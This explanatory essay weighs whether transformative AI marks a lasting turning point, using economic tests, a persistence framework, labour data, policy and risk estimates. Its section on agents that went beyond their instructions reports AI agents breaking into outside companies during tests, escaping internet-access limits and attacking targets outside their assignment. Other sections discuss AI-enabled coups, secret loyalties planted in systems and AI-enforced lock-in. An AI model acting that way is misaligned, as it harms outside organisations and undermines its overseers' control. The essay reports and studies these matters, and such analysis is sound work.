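The last row uses a test that Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish proposed in *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates*. People who expect to be far richer in twenty years have less reason to save now, and so do people who expect AI to kill them. In both cases people lend less, which raises real interest rates (rates after inflation). In a simple standard model, the real rate equals people's impatience plus the expected growth of their spending. With impatience of 1% a year, growth of 2% gives a real rate of 3%, and growth of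 30% gives 31%.

This test is attractive because investors, unlike survey respondents, lose money if they are wrong. Thirty-year inflation-protected US government bonds paid roughly 2.5% in 2025, so investors as a group were not confidently expecting explosive growth.

But they could still have thought it fairly likely. Suppose everyone expects 2% growth for ten years, then some chance of 30% growth for the next twenty.

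| Chance of explosive growth after ten years | Real interest rate on a thirty-year bond |
|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% |
| 10% | 3.3% |
| 50% | 5.3% |
| 90% | 10.4% |

A 10% chance barely changes the rate, because people still want the bond in case growth stays at 2%. Low rates are therefore good evidence against a widely shared, confident expectation of explosive growth, but poor evidence against a 10% chance of it. A rise of a third of a percentage point would be easy to confuse with the effect of government borrowing. AI companies are also borrowing heavily to build data centres, which could push rates up even if AI turns out to be an ordinary technology.

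## Which present developments in AI could have lasting effects?

AI could leave economic growth at 2% a year and still have effects that last for centuries, or it could cause a boom whose effects fade within a generation. The size of an event is a poor guide to how long its effects will last. Even the Black Death had no lasting effect on the size of the world's population. But in July 1787 a few dozen men in Philadelphia decided how many Senate seats each American state would have, and that rule is still in force.

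### A test with four parts

MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder (2022), in *The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework*, offer a way to estimate how much an event matters in the long run. They take some feature of the world that the event affects, such as a law or a medicine. V is the total value the feature contributes and T is how long it lasts. ΔV and ΔT are the differences the event makes to each, compared with what would otherwise have happened. They define three quantities:

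- Significance = ΔV / ΔT, the value per year over the extra years.
- Persistence = T.
- Contingency = ΔT / T, the share of the feature's lifetime that depends on the event.

Multiplying the three gives ΔV. Suppose a medicine saves 10,000 lives a year and doctors use it for 200 years before something better replaces it. If AI helped researchers find it ten years sooner, only ten of the 200 years are due to AI, so contingency is 5%. The product is 10,000 × 200 × 5%, or 100,000 lives. If nobody would ever have found the medicine without AI, contingency is 100% and the product is two million lives.

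When the future is uncertain, T becomes the expected duration, and a small chance of lasting a very long time can account for most of it. A law with a 90% chance of lasting ten years and a 10% chance of lasting a thousand has an expected life of 109 years. Two people who agree that the law will probably be gone in a decade can therefore disagree widely about its importance.

The framework provides three parts of a test, including scale, which it calls significance. The fourth part is whether people could reverse the development if they wanted to. A lasting development may still be reversible, because some things last only because people like them. Countries could stop vaccinating children next year, but they continue because vaccines work. Reversibility matters for identifying turning points early, because people have time to wait for better evidence if they can undo a mistake.

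### The Senate vote of 1787

A development can last because of how it began. David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, calls a sequence of economic changes path-dependent if long-past events, including accidents, can have an important influence on its outcome. His example was the QWERTY keyboard layout. Liebowitz and Margolis, in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, dispute how often this leads to bad results and question whether markets stay with an inferior product when people know about a better one. In a later paper, *Path Dependence and the Quest for Historical Economics*, David says that path dependence is neither necessary nor sufficient for market failure.

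A constitution is a clearer case than a keyboard because it specifies who may change it. At the Philadelphia convention that wrote the American one, delegates from large states wanted seats in both houses of Congress to depend on a state's contribution or population, while those from small states wanted every state to have an equal vote. The compromise gave the small states equality in the Senate, and it passed by a single vote, according to the U.S. Senate's *A Great Compromise*. Each state had one vote, but Massachusetts counted for neither side because its four delegates split evenly, as Madison's notes show in the National Park Service's *The Great Compromise*. If either of the two Massachusetts delegates in favour had switched, the vote would have been a tie and the compromise would have failed.

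The delegates might well have voted again if the result had been different, so the outcome may have been less contingent than it looks. Because the small states had threatened to break up the convention over the issue, another result that day could have led to the same rule a week later, or to no constitution at all.

The rule has lasted in large part because of a second decision. Under Article V (Constitution Annotated, 2022), no state may lose its equal vote in the Senate without its consent, so the states that gain from the rule can block its repeal. Its effects have also grown, though no one chose this. Virginia had about 13 times as many people as Delaware in 1790, and California now has nearly 70 times as many as Wyoming.

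Economists and futurists call a state of affairs like this locked in. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman say that a feature of society becomes locked in at a given time if its long-run outcome was notably uncertain before then and much less uncertain afterwards. MacAskill discusses their definition in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) and adds that a feature can be locked in even if rulers are able to change it, because they might never want to.

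### How AI could make institutions last

Most institutions eventually change because the people who run them die, and nobody can fully control what their successors will want. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that artificial general intelligence could remove this source of change. As Forethought retells the argument, a government with unrivalled power could write a constitution, train an AI system to understand and enforce it, and give that system control over the machines that do the work of soldiers and police. Copies kept in many places would protect the system from accidents. The system would keep learning, so someone would occasionally restart an original copy and use it to check whether the current version still interpreted the constitution the same way. MacAskill compares this to summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the American Constitution instead of relying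 on the Supreme Court.

The calculations in the table show why this would matter. They assume that an institution has the same chance of being overthrown or abandoned every year.

| Chance of ending each year | Expected life | Still standing after 100 years | Still standing after 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 50 years | 13% | About 1 in 600 million |
| 0.1% | 1,000 years | 90% | 37% |
| 0.01% | 10,000 years | 99% | 90% |

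The institution in the top row has almost no chance of lasting a thousand years, however well its founders designed it. To put an institution in one of the lower rows, AI would have to remove most of the usual causes of change, including rebellion, foreign conquest and new inventions, but it would not have to make the institution last forever.

Hanson doubts that AI could lock in values. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, on his blog Overcoming Bias, he points out that firms, cities and nations already outlive their members, yet their values often change greatly. Software can also be copied for ever, but programmers keep altering it, and it tends to decay. An AI system that never dies therefore need not keep the same goals. Even if it did, somebody would have to use it to take over the world, or rivals with other values would compete with it. Hanson thinks the only scenario MacAskill offers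 for such a takeover is a sudden leap by a single AI system, which Hanson considers unlikely.

The stored copies partly answer the first objection, since a city cannot consult its founders. On the second, MacAskill argues that one country could do the same within its own borders, or that two could build AI systems to enforce a treaty between them. But a country that froze its own constitution would still have to survive its neighbours. The argument is more convincing on how an institution could be preserved than on how anyone would get enough power to protect it. Karnofsky relied on lock-in when he argued that this could be the most important century in history, but he later called it a weak point and, in a post on his blog Cold Takes, described his main treatment of the subject as "pretty hand-wavy".

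MacAskill expects events this century to resolve about a third of the uncertainty about how good the long-run future will be, measured by the expected fall in variance. This figure is his own judgment, and nobody could check it. Some of the developments that might help resolve this uncertainty have already begun, so people can observe them.

### Fewer jobs for beginners

If machines did most paid work, it would be one of the largest changes in history. The best evidence that they have started to replace people concerns workers in their early twenties. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) tracks 3.5 to 5 million employees a month through the records of ADP, an American payroll company. It ranks occupations by how many of their tasks AI could affect and divides them into five groups.

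| Workers | Change in employment, November 2022 to June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Aged 22–25, in the two most exposed groups | About −11% |
| Aged 22–25, in the three least exposed groups | About +10% |
| All ages, in the most exposed group | About +4% |
| All ages, all occupations | About +6% |

Young people's employment in exposed occupations is at 89% of its starting level. If it had kept pace with the rest, it would have reached 110%, so it is 19% lower than it would have been. A year earlier the gap was 15%. The gap arises mainly because employers hire fewer young people. There is no comparable gap for experienced workers.

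A plausible explanation is that AI is good at what universities and textbooks teach, which is most of what a beginner has to offer, while older workers also know things that nobody has written down. Consistent with this, young people's employment has fallen mainly in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them, while employment is flat or rising in occupations where people use it to help with their own work.

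Brynjolfsson and his co-authors do not claim to have shown that AI caused the gap. The gap shrinks when they account for the education that different occupations require, and exposed and unexposed occupations were already diverging somewhat before ChatGPT. The gap is also larger in ADP's records than in national surveys, perhaps because ADP's sample contains more large firms and more exposed jobs than the economy as a whole. But higher interest rates, a popular alternative explanation, do not explain the gap well. In a summary of the update, the three point out that it kept widening long after rates had peaked.

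SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, reports that other researchers have found similar effects on the hiring of young people in the United States and Britain, beginning in 2022. OpenAI didn't release ChatGPT until November 30 of that year, which makes it harder to attribute the effects to ChatGPT.

European results conflict more clearly. Infobae's *Cómo puede afectar la inteligencia artificial a los empleos de entrada* (2026) compares two of them. The ifo Institute in Munich found that the number of Germans aged 20 to 24 working full-time in highly exposed occupations had fallen 14% since the third quarter of 2022, from about 279,000 to 239,000, while total employment in those occupations rose 1.8%. Eurofound, an EU agency, looked at all 27 member countries and found no sign that AI had hurt young people in particular. Their hiring rate fell from 17.9% to 15.9% between 2022 and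 2025, but the rate for people aged 30 to 49 fell by a slightly larger proportion, from 10.2% to 8.9%.

Both studies could be right. Eurofound mainly studied people aged 15 to 29 and classified occupations by how much workers actually use AI, while ifo classified them by how much AI could affect them. A real fall among beginners in some German offices could disappear in an average over so many countries and ages. ifo's researchers also mention demographic change and longer training as other possible causes of the German fall.

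For now, firms can reverse cuts in graduate hiring fairly easily, because an employer who hires too few graduates this year can hire more next year. A decade of reduced hiring would be harder to repair, since today's beginners will be the experienced staff of the 2030s. No single decision controls the outcome, because thousands of firms face the same prices and can use the same software. If one firm chooses not to replace people with software, a competitor probably will.

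Brynjolfsson and his colleagues now update their main results every month. If the gap spreads to workers in their thirties and forties, and employment in the most exposed occupations then falls for all ages, machines will have started to replace workers in general. If the gap closes while firms use more AI, something other than AI probably caused it.

### Power without people's cooperation

Rulers have always needed other people. A general who wants to overthrow the government needs soldiers who will follow him, and a dictator needs clerks, engineers and taxpayers. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI could remove this check, and they describe three ways a small group might take advantage:

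- A head of state or of a company could replace staff with AI systems that are loyal to that person and never refuse an order.
- Developers could hide a secret loyalty in systems that a government or army later relies on.
- A few people could have sole access to AI that is much better than anyone else's at planning, persuasion, weapons design or hacking.

There is no public record of anyone attempting such a coup, so the case rests on reasoning about what AI would make possible. One condition for such a coup has appeared in a mild form. In September 2026, OpenAI restricted the full hacking abilities of its GPT-6 Astra model to a small group of testers, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*. This was a reasonable precaution against criminals, but it also means that a few people at one company can use abilities that almost everyone else lacks. Such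 restrictions will become more common as models become more dangerous.

For now, competition makes a monopoly of this kind unlikely. In late September 2026, Artificial Analysis, a company that rates AI models, scored the leading model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, at 58 on its index. Xiaomi claimed a score of about 46 for a model that anyone can download. Most weapons and nearly all police forces also still need people to operate them. The danger would grow if one developer's lead widened sharply, or if an army bought autonomous weapons that obeyed one person's commands without requiring a second authority to approve those commands.

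People could also gradually lose power without anyone seizing it. Kulveit and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state even if no single advance in AI is transformative. Institutions serve people partly because they depend on people's work and participation. If AI does the work, companies and governments that rely on it will tend to do better than those that don't, and they will have less reason to serve people. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) traces one version of this, in which AI becomes capable enough for wide use, people lose jobs that paid a living wage, and they can no longer afford what they need to survive.

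There is little evidence that AI is displacing workers. Labour's share of American output is at a record low, but tariffs explain part of the fall. A new critique, *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), points out that scenarios in which people lose their place in society assume AI will keep advancing without interruption as this happens. That assumption is doubtful, because someone has to pay for the data centres, and people who have lost their incomes buy less and may vote for governments that halt construction. Pensioners also cast doubt on the idea that people lose political influence when they are no longer needed as workers or soldiers. They do little paid work and rarely serve in the military, yet politicians in most democracies court them because they vote.

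Still, pensioners gained their political power in societies that needed workers, and many had been workers themselves. No country has yet tested whether votes alone can protect people whom the economy no longer needs. Government accounts would provide some warning. If states came to raise most of their revenue from a few AI companies and little from wage earners' taxes, the incentive that Kulveit and colleagues describe would have measurably weakened.

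A coup depends on the decisions of a few people and on whether someone stops them. A gradual loss of influence depends less on particular choices, since no one has to plan it. It might also be hard to reverse, because by the time most people objected, they would have little bargaining power left.

### AI agents that went beyond their instructions

AI systems might also take power for themselves, and in 2026 they repeatedly did things nobody asked them to do. In July, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. METR investigated independently and found that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents took part. OpenAI contained them and suspended part of its training for two weeks. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during tests with faulty settings. It later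 halted its outside hacking tests and stopped its riskier kinds of training for several weeks.

In September another OpenAI agent got past the limits on its internet access. OpenAI stopped that training run and said it would also pause other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. It then shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that in internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope.

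None of this has lasted long, and the companies were able to stop the agents. METR thought the agents in the Hugging Face case were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored. That looks more like extreme cheating on an exam than an attempt to escape human control, and better isolation might have prevented it.

But better isolation wouldn't change what a model does when it gets the chance. The UK's AI Security Institute measured this in a simulation, with some of the model's safeguards turned off. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*, Astra completed an attack on targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. These rates count completed attacks, so the increase could have come from Astra succeeding more often, even if it tried no more often than Sol.

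For unrequested actions by AI agents to have lasting effects, the agents would have to do something their developers couldn't undo, such as keep running on computers that nobody had found. Developers could also pass the fault on to later models by letting models that behave this way do much of the work of building them. A steady fall in the rate of unrequested actions as models improve would suggest an ordinary engineering problem. A single incident that a company couldn't end would be much more worrying than all the incidents of 2026 combined. Developers still have a great deal of influence over which of these happens, since they decide how to train the agents and what to connect them to.

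### The first rules, and how easily they could end

Governments and companies took their first serious steps to control advanced AI in the same months. Some of these steps would be much harder to abandon than others.

| Measure | Force | Who could end it |
|---|---|---|
| The European Commission's power to fine makers of general-purpose AI models, from August 2026 | Binding law | EU lawmakers |
| The White House accord of 29 September 2026, on internal controls and outside auditors | Voluntary | Any company, for its own part |
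| The US–China dialogue and channel for reporting AI incidents, announced on 25 September 2026 | An agreement to talk | Either government |
| The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic | Each company's own decision | The same company |

Only the European law is binding on companies. The Commission can fine the maker of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Yet European lawmakers have already softened other parts of the law. According to the National Law Review, an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk uses of AI to December 2027 and August 2028.

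Six companies signed the White House accord: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Trump called it "morally binding", but no court can enforce it. The American government calls its talks with China the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while the Chinese government calls them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The two governments set November as the deadline for their next exchange.

Weak first rules can still matter a great deal because of path dependence. A law creates officials whose job is to apply it, and companies that have spent money on complying want their competitors to do the same. Other governments copy its definitions. A rule adopted in a hurry may shape what later legislatures consider normal. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will add another set of duties for developers of the most advanced models. These measures are probably the most contingent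 of the five developments, because so few people are involved and there is so little precedent.

In the Senate, the small states got equal votes and a veto over losing them, but nobody can veto the end of a pause. Anthropic's experience shows how quickly a company can drop a promise. In February 2026 it rewrote its safety policy and, according to Semafor, dropped its pledge to stop developing models if it lacked adequate safeguards. Five months later it did pause some of its work, but by its own choice.

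Hanson warns that a central power able to limit competition between values could itself cause the lock-in that MacAskill wants to prevent. An international body that could stop any country from training a dangerous model could pose this risk, because it would also have considerable power over what the permitted models do.

The dialogue would look more durable if it survived a serious quarrel between the two governments over another issue. A similar sign for the European law would be the first time the Commission makes a company change or withdraw a model it wanted to sell. If that hasn't happened after several years and several more incidents, the rules of 2026 will probably count as a false start.

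### Discoveries that nobody can take back

Scientific results, by contrast, are nearly impossible to reverse. A mathematical proof stays true, and people who have learned how to make a medicine or a weapon can't be made to forget it. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by one of its unreleased models. Many come with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors.

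AI has also begun to design genomes. In 2025 Samuel King, Brian Hie and colleagues used an AI model to write complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. They tested roughly 300 designs, and 16 produced working viruses. Such viruses might eventually help doctors treat infections that resist antibiotics.

It is often hard to tell how much such results depend on AI. In September 2026 Anthropic said that Claude had helped to discover a new enzyme system. According to the New York Times, a group in Copenhagen replied that it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. If the group would have published within a year anyway, and the knowledge is useful for a century, then contingency (the share of that century in which the world would otherwise have lacked the knowledge) is about 1%. For many famous discoveries, two or more other people were close to the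 same result, so AI may usually bring results forward by a few years. Over thousands of discoveries that would still be a very large effect, and early results could also speed up later ones.

Proofs and genomes aren't yet evidence of such an acceleration in anything people use. A new medicine has to go through years of trials, which AI can't shorten much as long as they require human patients. American regulators approve roughly 50 new medicines a year, give or take about seven. If the average rose to 75, the change would stand out within a year or two, but it would come a decade after the discoveries that caused it. The number of medicines entering their first trials would rise sooner, although many of those medicines will fail.

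The same knowledge could help people who want to cause harm, including by engineering a pandemic. In June 2026 Anthropic judged that its Mythos 5 model, without safeguards, could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but that it did not cross the company's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. There is less evidence about people without training. The one randomised trial of whether AI helps novices with biology laboratory work used models from mid-2025 and found no significant improvement in how many finished the full set of tasks. Later models are much better, so the trial is weak evidence about them.

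### The five developments compared

In the table, E marks a judgement that rests mainly on evidence and A one that rests mainly on argument.

| Development | Scale | Persistence | Contingency | Could people reverse it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machines replacing labour | Small so far, and the cause is disputed (E); very large if it spreads to most jobs (A) | Decades or more if AI keeps improving (A) | Low, since many firms face the same choice (A) | Yes at present (A); much harder once people have lost the skills (A) |
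| Power passing to a few people, or away from people | Little visible so far (E); extreme if it happens (A) | Possibly centuries, if AI can preserve institutions (A) | High for a coup, low for gradual loss (A) | Probably not, once it is complete (A) |
| Agents exceeding their instructions | Several real breaches, with limited damage (E) | Weeks so far (E) | High, since developers choose how to train and connect them (A) | Yes in the 2026 cases (E) |
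| First rules and agreements | Some work delayed, and one release shelved (E) | Short for voluntary pauses (E); unknown for laws (A) | High (A) | Yes, and some already changed (E) |
| AI in science and biology | Many new results, with few yet in use (E) | Very long for knowledge (E) | Often low for a single discovery (A) | No for knowledge (E); partly for its use (A) |

Most of the evidence covers scale and what has happened so far, while nearly every large claim about persistence rests on argument. This is hard to avoid when ChatGPT is only four years old. Contingency is even harder to establish because nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise. Even the one-vote margin of 1787 leaves some doubt about whether the outcome was contingent.

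How easily each development could be reversed, shown in the last column, usually gets too little attention. Companies and lawmakers have reversed several decisions about AI within months, so waiting for better evidence about those decisions does little harm. The possible concentration of power has the weakest evidence of the five developments and would be among the hardest to reverse, so an observer who waited for proof could easily wait too long.

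## How does transformative AI compare with other candidate turning points?

Waiting for proof is risky with other developments too. Nuclear weapons, engineered pandemics, climate change, falling fertility and the settlement of space could each change the world permanently, and some give far more warning than AI does.

| Candidate | What would change for good | How it would happen | Roughly when | How far ahead people can see it |
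|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformative AI | Economic growth, and perhaps who holds power | Machines do people's work, including research | Survey medians run from the 2030s to after 2100 | Poorly; forecasts have moved by decades within a few years |
| Nuclear weapons | Population and institutions, if civilisation never recovered | A large war, then famine as smoke blocks sunlight | Any day, or never | Nobody can date a war |
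| Engineered pandemics | The same | Someone releases a germ built to spread and kill | Any time once enough people have the skill | The tools are visible, but an attack may not be |
| Climate change | Temperatures and sea levels for thousands of years | Carbon dioxide builds up in the air | Already under way | Decades, within a range |
| Falling fertility | Population shrinks, and new ideas may come more slowly | Each generation is smaller than the last | World population peaks around the 2080s | Decades for numbers of people, less for birth rates |
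| Settlement of space | Humanity stops depending on one planet | People or machines build colonies that can support themselves | Centuries or more, unless AI speeds it up | Physics sets limits but gives no date |

### Population and climate

The United Nations projected in 2024 that the world's population would rise from about 8.2 billion to a peak of about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s and then fall. Dean Spears and Michael Geruso, economists at the University of Texas, describe what could follow in *After the Spike* (2025). A generation needs about 2.1 births per woman to replace itself. If women everywhere had 1.6, roughly the American figure, each generation would be about a quarter smaller than the last, and yearly births would fall by three quarters in five generations. In the long fertility records, Spears and Geruso find no country where lifetime births per woman fell below 1.9 and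 later returned to replacement level. They also argue that depopulation will come too late to help with climate change, because people need to cut emissions while the population is still near its peak.

Demography is the most predictable of these fields, but even its forecasters have missed turning points. Demographers are good at following people who have already been born, but much worse at predicting how many children they will have. In the 1930s, many of them expected Western populations to start shrinking soon, and then the baby boom came. The UN repeatedly projected that South Korea's birth rate would recover, but it fell to 0.72 births per woman in 2023.

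Charles Jones worked out what a shrinking population could do to growth in *The End of Economic Growth?* (2020). In his simplest model, the growth rate of ideas, and so of incomes, is proportional to the number of people. If incomes now grow at a rate g and the population shrinks at a rate η, income per person eventually rises by a factor of:

e^(g/η)

If income growth starts at 2% a year and the population shrinks by 1% a year, incomes rise about sevenfold and then level off. If ideas also get harder to find as quickly as Bloom's figures suggest, incomes don't even double. Jones calls this outcome an "Empty Planet", in which living standards stagnate while the population gradually vanishes. It would be a turning point as large as the Industrial Revolution, in the opposite direction, but it would be slow. In the simpler model, growth takes about 70 years to fall from 2% to 1%.

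Warming is also slow, and physicists understand its main cause. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The Precipice Revisited*, a 2024 update to his book on threats to humanity's future, divides the problem into how much carbon people will emit, how much that will warm the planet, and how much damage the warming will do. For the warming, scientists estimate the climate sensitivity S, the number of degrees by which the planet would eventually warm if carbon dioxide doubled. For other concentrations, the warming is roughly:

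S × log₂(C / 280)

C is the concentration in parts per million, which rose from 280 before industry to about 420 in 2023. If S is between 2.5 and 4 degrees, which the UN's climate panel now considers likely, holding carbon dioxide at the 2023 level would eventually warm the planet by about 1.5 to 2.3 degrees, leaving out other gases. The previous likely range, 1.5 to 4.5 degrees, had stood for about forty years. As Ord points out, extreme warming is now less likely because the range is narrower and because emissions are well below the worst of the standard scenarios.

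Climate scientists have a good record of forecasting warming. Zeke Hausfather and three colleagues checked 17 projections that modellers had published between 1970 and 2007. Ten matched the warming that followed, and 14 did after they corrected for wrong guesses about emissions. The modellers predicted how the climate would respond to emissions better than they predicted the emissions themselves. The damage from warming also depends on what people do, so it is the hardest of Ord's three steps to forecast.

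### Weapons, germs and colonies

Nobody can project a war in this way. Ord wrote in his book that it seemed almost unthinkable for great powers to fight each other this decade. Russia invaded Ukraine two years after the book came out, and he says this brought nuclear powers substantially closer to nuclear war. Warhead stockpiles have fallen since 1986, but he thinks they will probably rise. The United States and Russia could not extend New START, the main treaty limiting their arsenals, beyond February 2026. The MacArthur Foundation, which had provided about 45% of the funding for work on nuclear peace and arms reduction, has withdrawn from the field.

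Ord rated the danger of extinction no higher because scientists know of no way a war with today's arsenals would kill everyone, though much larger arsenals could change that. Nuclear weapons are therefore an odd candidate. They have had a lasting effect on how great powers behave, but they have not yet changed the long-run trends in population or income, and might never do so.

With engineered pandemics, observers can at least watch the tools spread. Very few people want to cause one, but the danger grows with the number who could. If one capable person in a million would do it, the chance that at least one person would is 0.1% when 1,000 people have the skill and nearly 10% when 100,000 do.

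Defences are improving too. Experts expected a Covid-19 vaccine to take at least a couple of years, but scientists had several ready within one. Laboratories can now sequence all the genetic material in a sample of waste water, which could reveal a new germ before anyone has symptoms. Better filters and germicidal ultraviolet light could clean the air in offices and schools. But Ord was surprised by how little governments spent on preparing for the next pandemic. He also found that people united against Covid-19 for only a few months before dividing along the usual national and political lines.

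Settling space would mean that a disaster on one planet could no longer kill everyone, and it would let civilisation grow far beyond what Earth can support. MacAskill (2020), in *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, doubts that the first benefit is large, because the yearly risk of a collision with a very large asteroid is only about one in a hundred million, and a hostile AI could follow people to another planet. He also thinks that people may stay mainly on Earth for thousands or tens of thousands of years, partly because shrinking populations could slow growth. Even a civilisation spread across the solar system would remain fairly closely connected, since light crosses the asteroid belt in about an hour but takes four years to reach the nearest star.

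### Estimates of risk by cause

Ord's estimates are the best-known attempt to compare these dangers in numbers. They cover existential catastrophe, the permanent loss of humanity's potential through extinction, a collapse with no recovery or a dystopia with no escape. *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020) gives his total as 1 in 6. The table compares his figures with the median forecasts of extinction by 2100 from the 2022 tournament, whose results the Forecasting Research Institute published in 2023. The tournament counted humanity as extinct if fewer than 5,000 people survived.

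| Cause | Ord, existential catastrophe within 100 years | Specialists, extinction by 2100 | Superforecasters, extinction by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 10% | 3% | 0.38% |
| Engineered pandemics | 3.3% | 1% | 0.01% |
| Nuclear war | 0.1% | 0.55% | 0.07% |
| All causes | 17% | 6% | 1% |

Ord, the specialists and the superforecasters all rank AI as the greatest risk. The specialists put that risk about eight times as high as the superforecasters do, and the risk from engineered pandemics a hundred times as high. Ord's estimates also include outcomes other than extinction, which should make them higher than the others, but his estimate for nuclear war is lower than the specialists'.

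Superforecasters in the tournament ranked the risks differently when asked about a smaller disaster, one that kills at least a tenth of humanity within five years. They put nuclear war first, at 4%, with AI at 2.1%. Specialists still put AI first, at 12%, with nuclear war at 8%.

No one can score these forecasts yet, but Karger and colleagues found that the participants most worried about AI overestimated how worried the others were. The most worried participants also made unusually extreme forecasts about the distant future, but not about the next few years.

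Ord wrote that each of his estimates could easily be three times too high or too low. That puts the risk from AI between about 3% and 30% and the risk from engineered pandemics between 1% and 10%, so even his ranking of the top two risks is uncertain. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* argues that a factor of three is still too confident for such a topic. It also says that Ord's meaning of "unaligned AI" is unclear. If he meant only systems that seize power for themselves, his figure leaves out people who use AI to seize power, and the total risk from AI would be higher.

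These figures also cover only disasters. Ord puts the risk from climate change and from other environmental damage, which includes overpopulation, at 1 in 1,000 each, but he gives no estimate for a shrinking population. A new growth regime in which everyone grew rich would not be listed either, although it would be one of the largest turning points in history.

The estimates for AI have also become outdated faster than those for climate. AI researchers changed the kind of machine people were worried about in roughly the time it took climate scientists to narrow one range. The main AI scenario in Ord's book was about agents trained to pursue a goal, like the game-playing systems of the time. By 2024 the leading systems were language models, which learn from human writing and don't inherently pursue goals, so Ord thought his scenario no longer directly applied. He expected people to build agents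 out of these models, and they soon did, including the ones that broke into Hugging Face.

### Parfit's hinge of history

Ord's estimate of 1 in 6 suggests a much larger claim, that people alive now can affect the future more than anyone before or after them. The philosopher Derek Parfit wrote in 1984 that the next few centuries would be the most important in human history, and in 2011 that "we live during the hinge of history." He went further in a 2015 talk at Oxford, saying that if there is no other intelligent life, this may be the most critical period in the history of the universe, because humanity could either found a civilisation that lasts for billions of years or destroy itself first. He expected the danger to fall once people had spread to other planets. But he mostly made the claim in passing and never argued for it at length.

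MacAskill made the idea precise enough to test by measuring a time's influence as how much good a person could expect to do by spending a fixed amount of resources then rather than investing them. This depends on knowledge as well as opportunity. A hunter-gatherer was not influential in this sense if they could have redirected all of history but had no way of knowing that.

He chose this definition because he wanted to know whether people who care about the distant future should spend their money now or save it. At a real return of 5% a year, an investment grows about 17,000-fold in 200 years, so spending now is better only if today's opportunities are extraordinarily good.

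His main argument starts from how long humanity might last. If it lasts a million years, or 10,000 centuries, only one of those centuries can be the most influential, so before we look at any evidence, the chance that it is ours is 1 in 10,000.

There is evidence, such as nuclear weapons and rapid progress in AI, that our century is the most influential one. Suppose people would certainly see such evidence in the most influential century but in only one out of 100 ordinary centuries, which makes it 100 times more likely in the most influential one. Out of 10,000 centuries, people in about 100 ordinary ones would also see it, so the chance that ours is the most influential is only about 1%.

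The answer depends heavily on how long humanity lasts:

| Centuries in all | Chance before the evidence | Chance after it |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 50% |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 1% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0001% | 0.01% |

Because turning points are rare, looking for them produces false alarms, as with the diplomatic cables. MacAskill mentions Li Si, an adviser to the king of Qin in ancient China, who urged the king to conquer his rivals because "this is the one moment in 10,000 ages." People could have said much the same during the rise of Christianity, the Reformation or the world wars. If 10% of ordinary centuries looked like hinges, the evidence would be only ten times likelier in a real hinge century than in an ordinary one, and the final chance of a real hinge would be 0.1%.

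In *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* (2019), the online post that led to the paper, MacAskill gave a probability of between 0.1% and 1% that we are, although he said the range felt "very made-up." He also compared the claim to dealing a pack of cards in perfect order. Just as a player who sees this should suspect that nobody shuffled the pack, people should suspect reasoning that puts them at the most important moment in history.

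MacAskill's other argument is that knowledge has been improving over time. An educated European in 1600 knew nothing about the length of the future or most of the threats to it, and accepted slavery and torture. MacAskill thinks such a person would have done more good by passing money on to us than by spending it on the causes of the day. If knowledge keeps improving, people in 2400 may think the same about us.

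### Whether early centuries deserve a higher prior

Ord replied in the comments on the 2019 post that the conclusion depends mostly on the starting probability, and that MacAskill's is far too low. Some events, such as extinction or a permanent lock-in, can happen only once. Early centuries are therefore more likely than late ones to contain such an event, even if the risk per century never changes.

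Ord proposed starting from Laplace's rule of succession. If something has not happened in n periods, and we know nothing else about how likely it is, the rule gives the chance that it happens in the next period as:

1 / (n + 2)

Humans have existed for about 2,000 centuries, which gives a starting chance of about 1 in 2,000. But Ord prefers to count lives instead of centuries, since far more people are alive now than in most past centuries. By his figures, about a twentieth of everyone who has ever lived is alive today, so the starting chance becomes about 1 in 20, or 1 in 40 with a slightly different rule. He thinks ordinary evidence could easily raise either figure above 10%. If the evidence were 100 times likelier when the hypothesis is true than when it is false, 1 in 20 would become 84%.

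MacAskill answered that this rule gives absurd results elsewhere. The first person who ever lived would have had to see a 50% chance that nobody stronger would ever be born, even if they knew billions of people would follow. The result also depends on when the count begins. Counting from the Industrial Revolution, about three centuries ago, gives 20%, while counting from the start of farming gives about 1%.

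Ord replied that he would not apply the rule to strength, because a strong person today doesn't prevent a stronger one from being born tomorrow. He also objected that MacAskill's starting probability implies that extinction or lock-in in the next century is almost impossible, and that nobody should be that sure before looking at the evidence.

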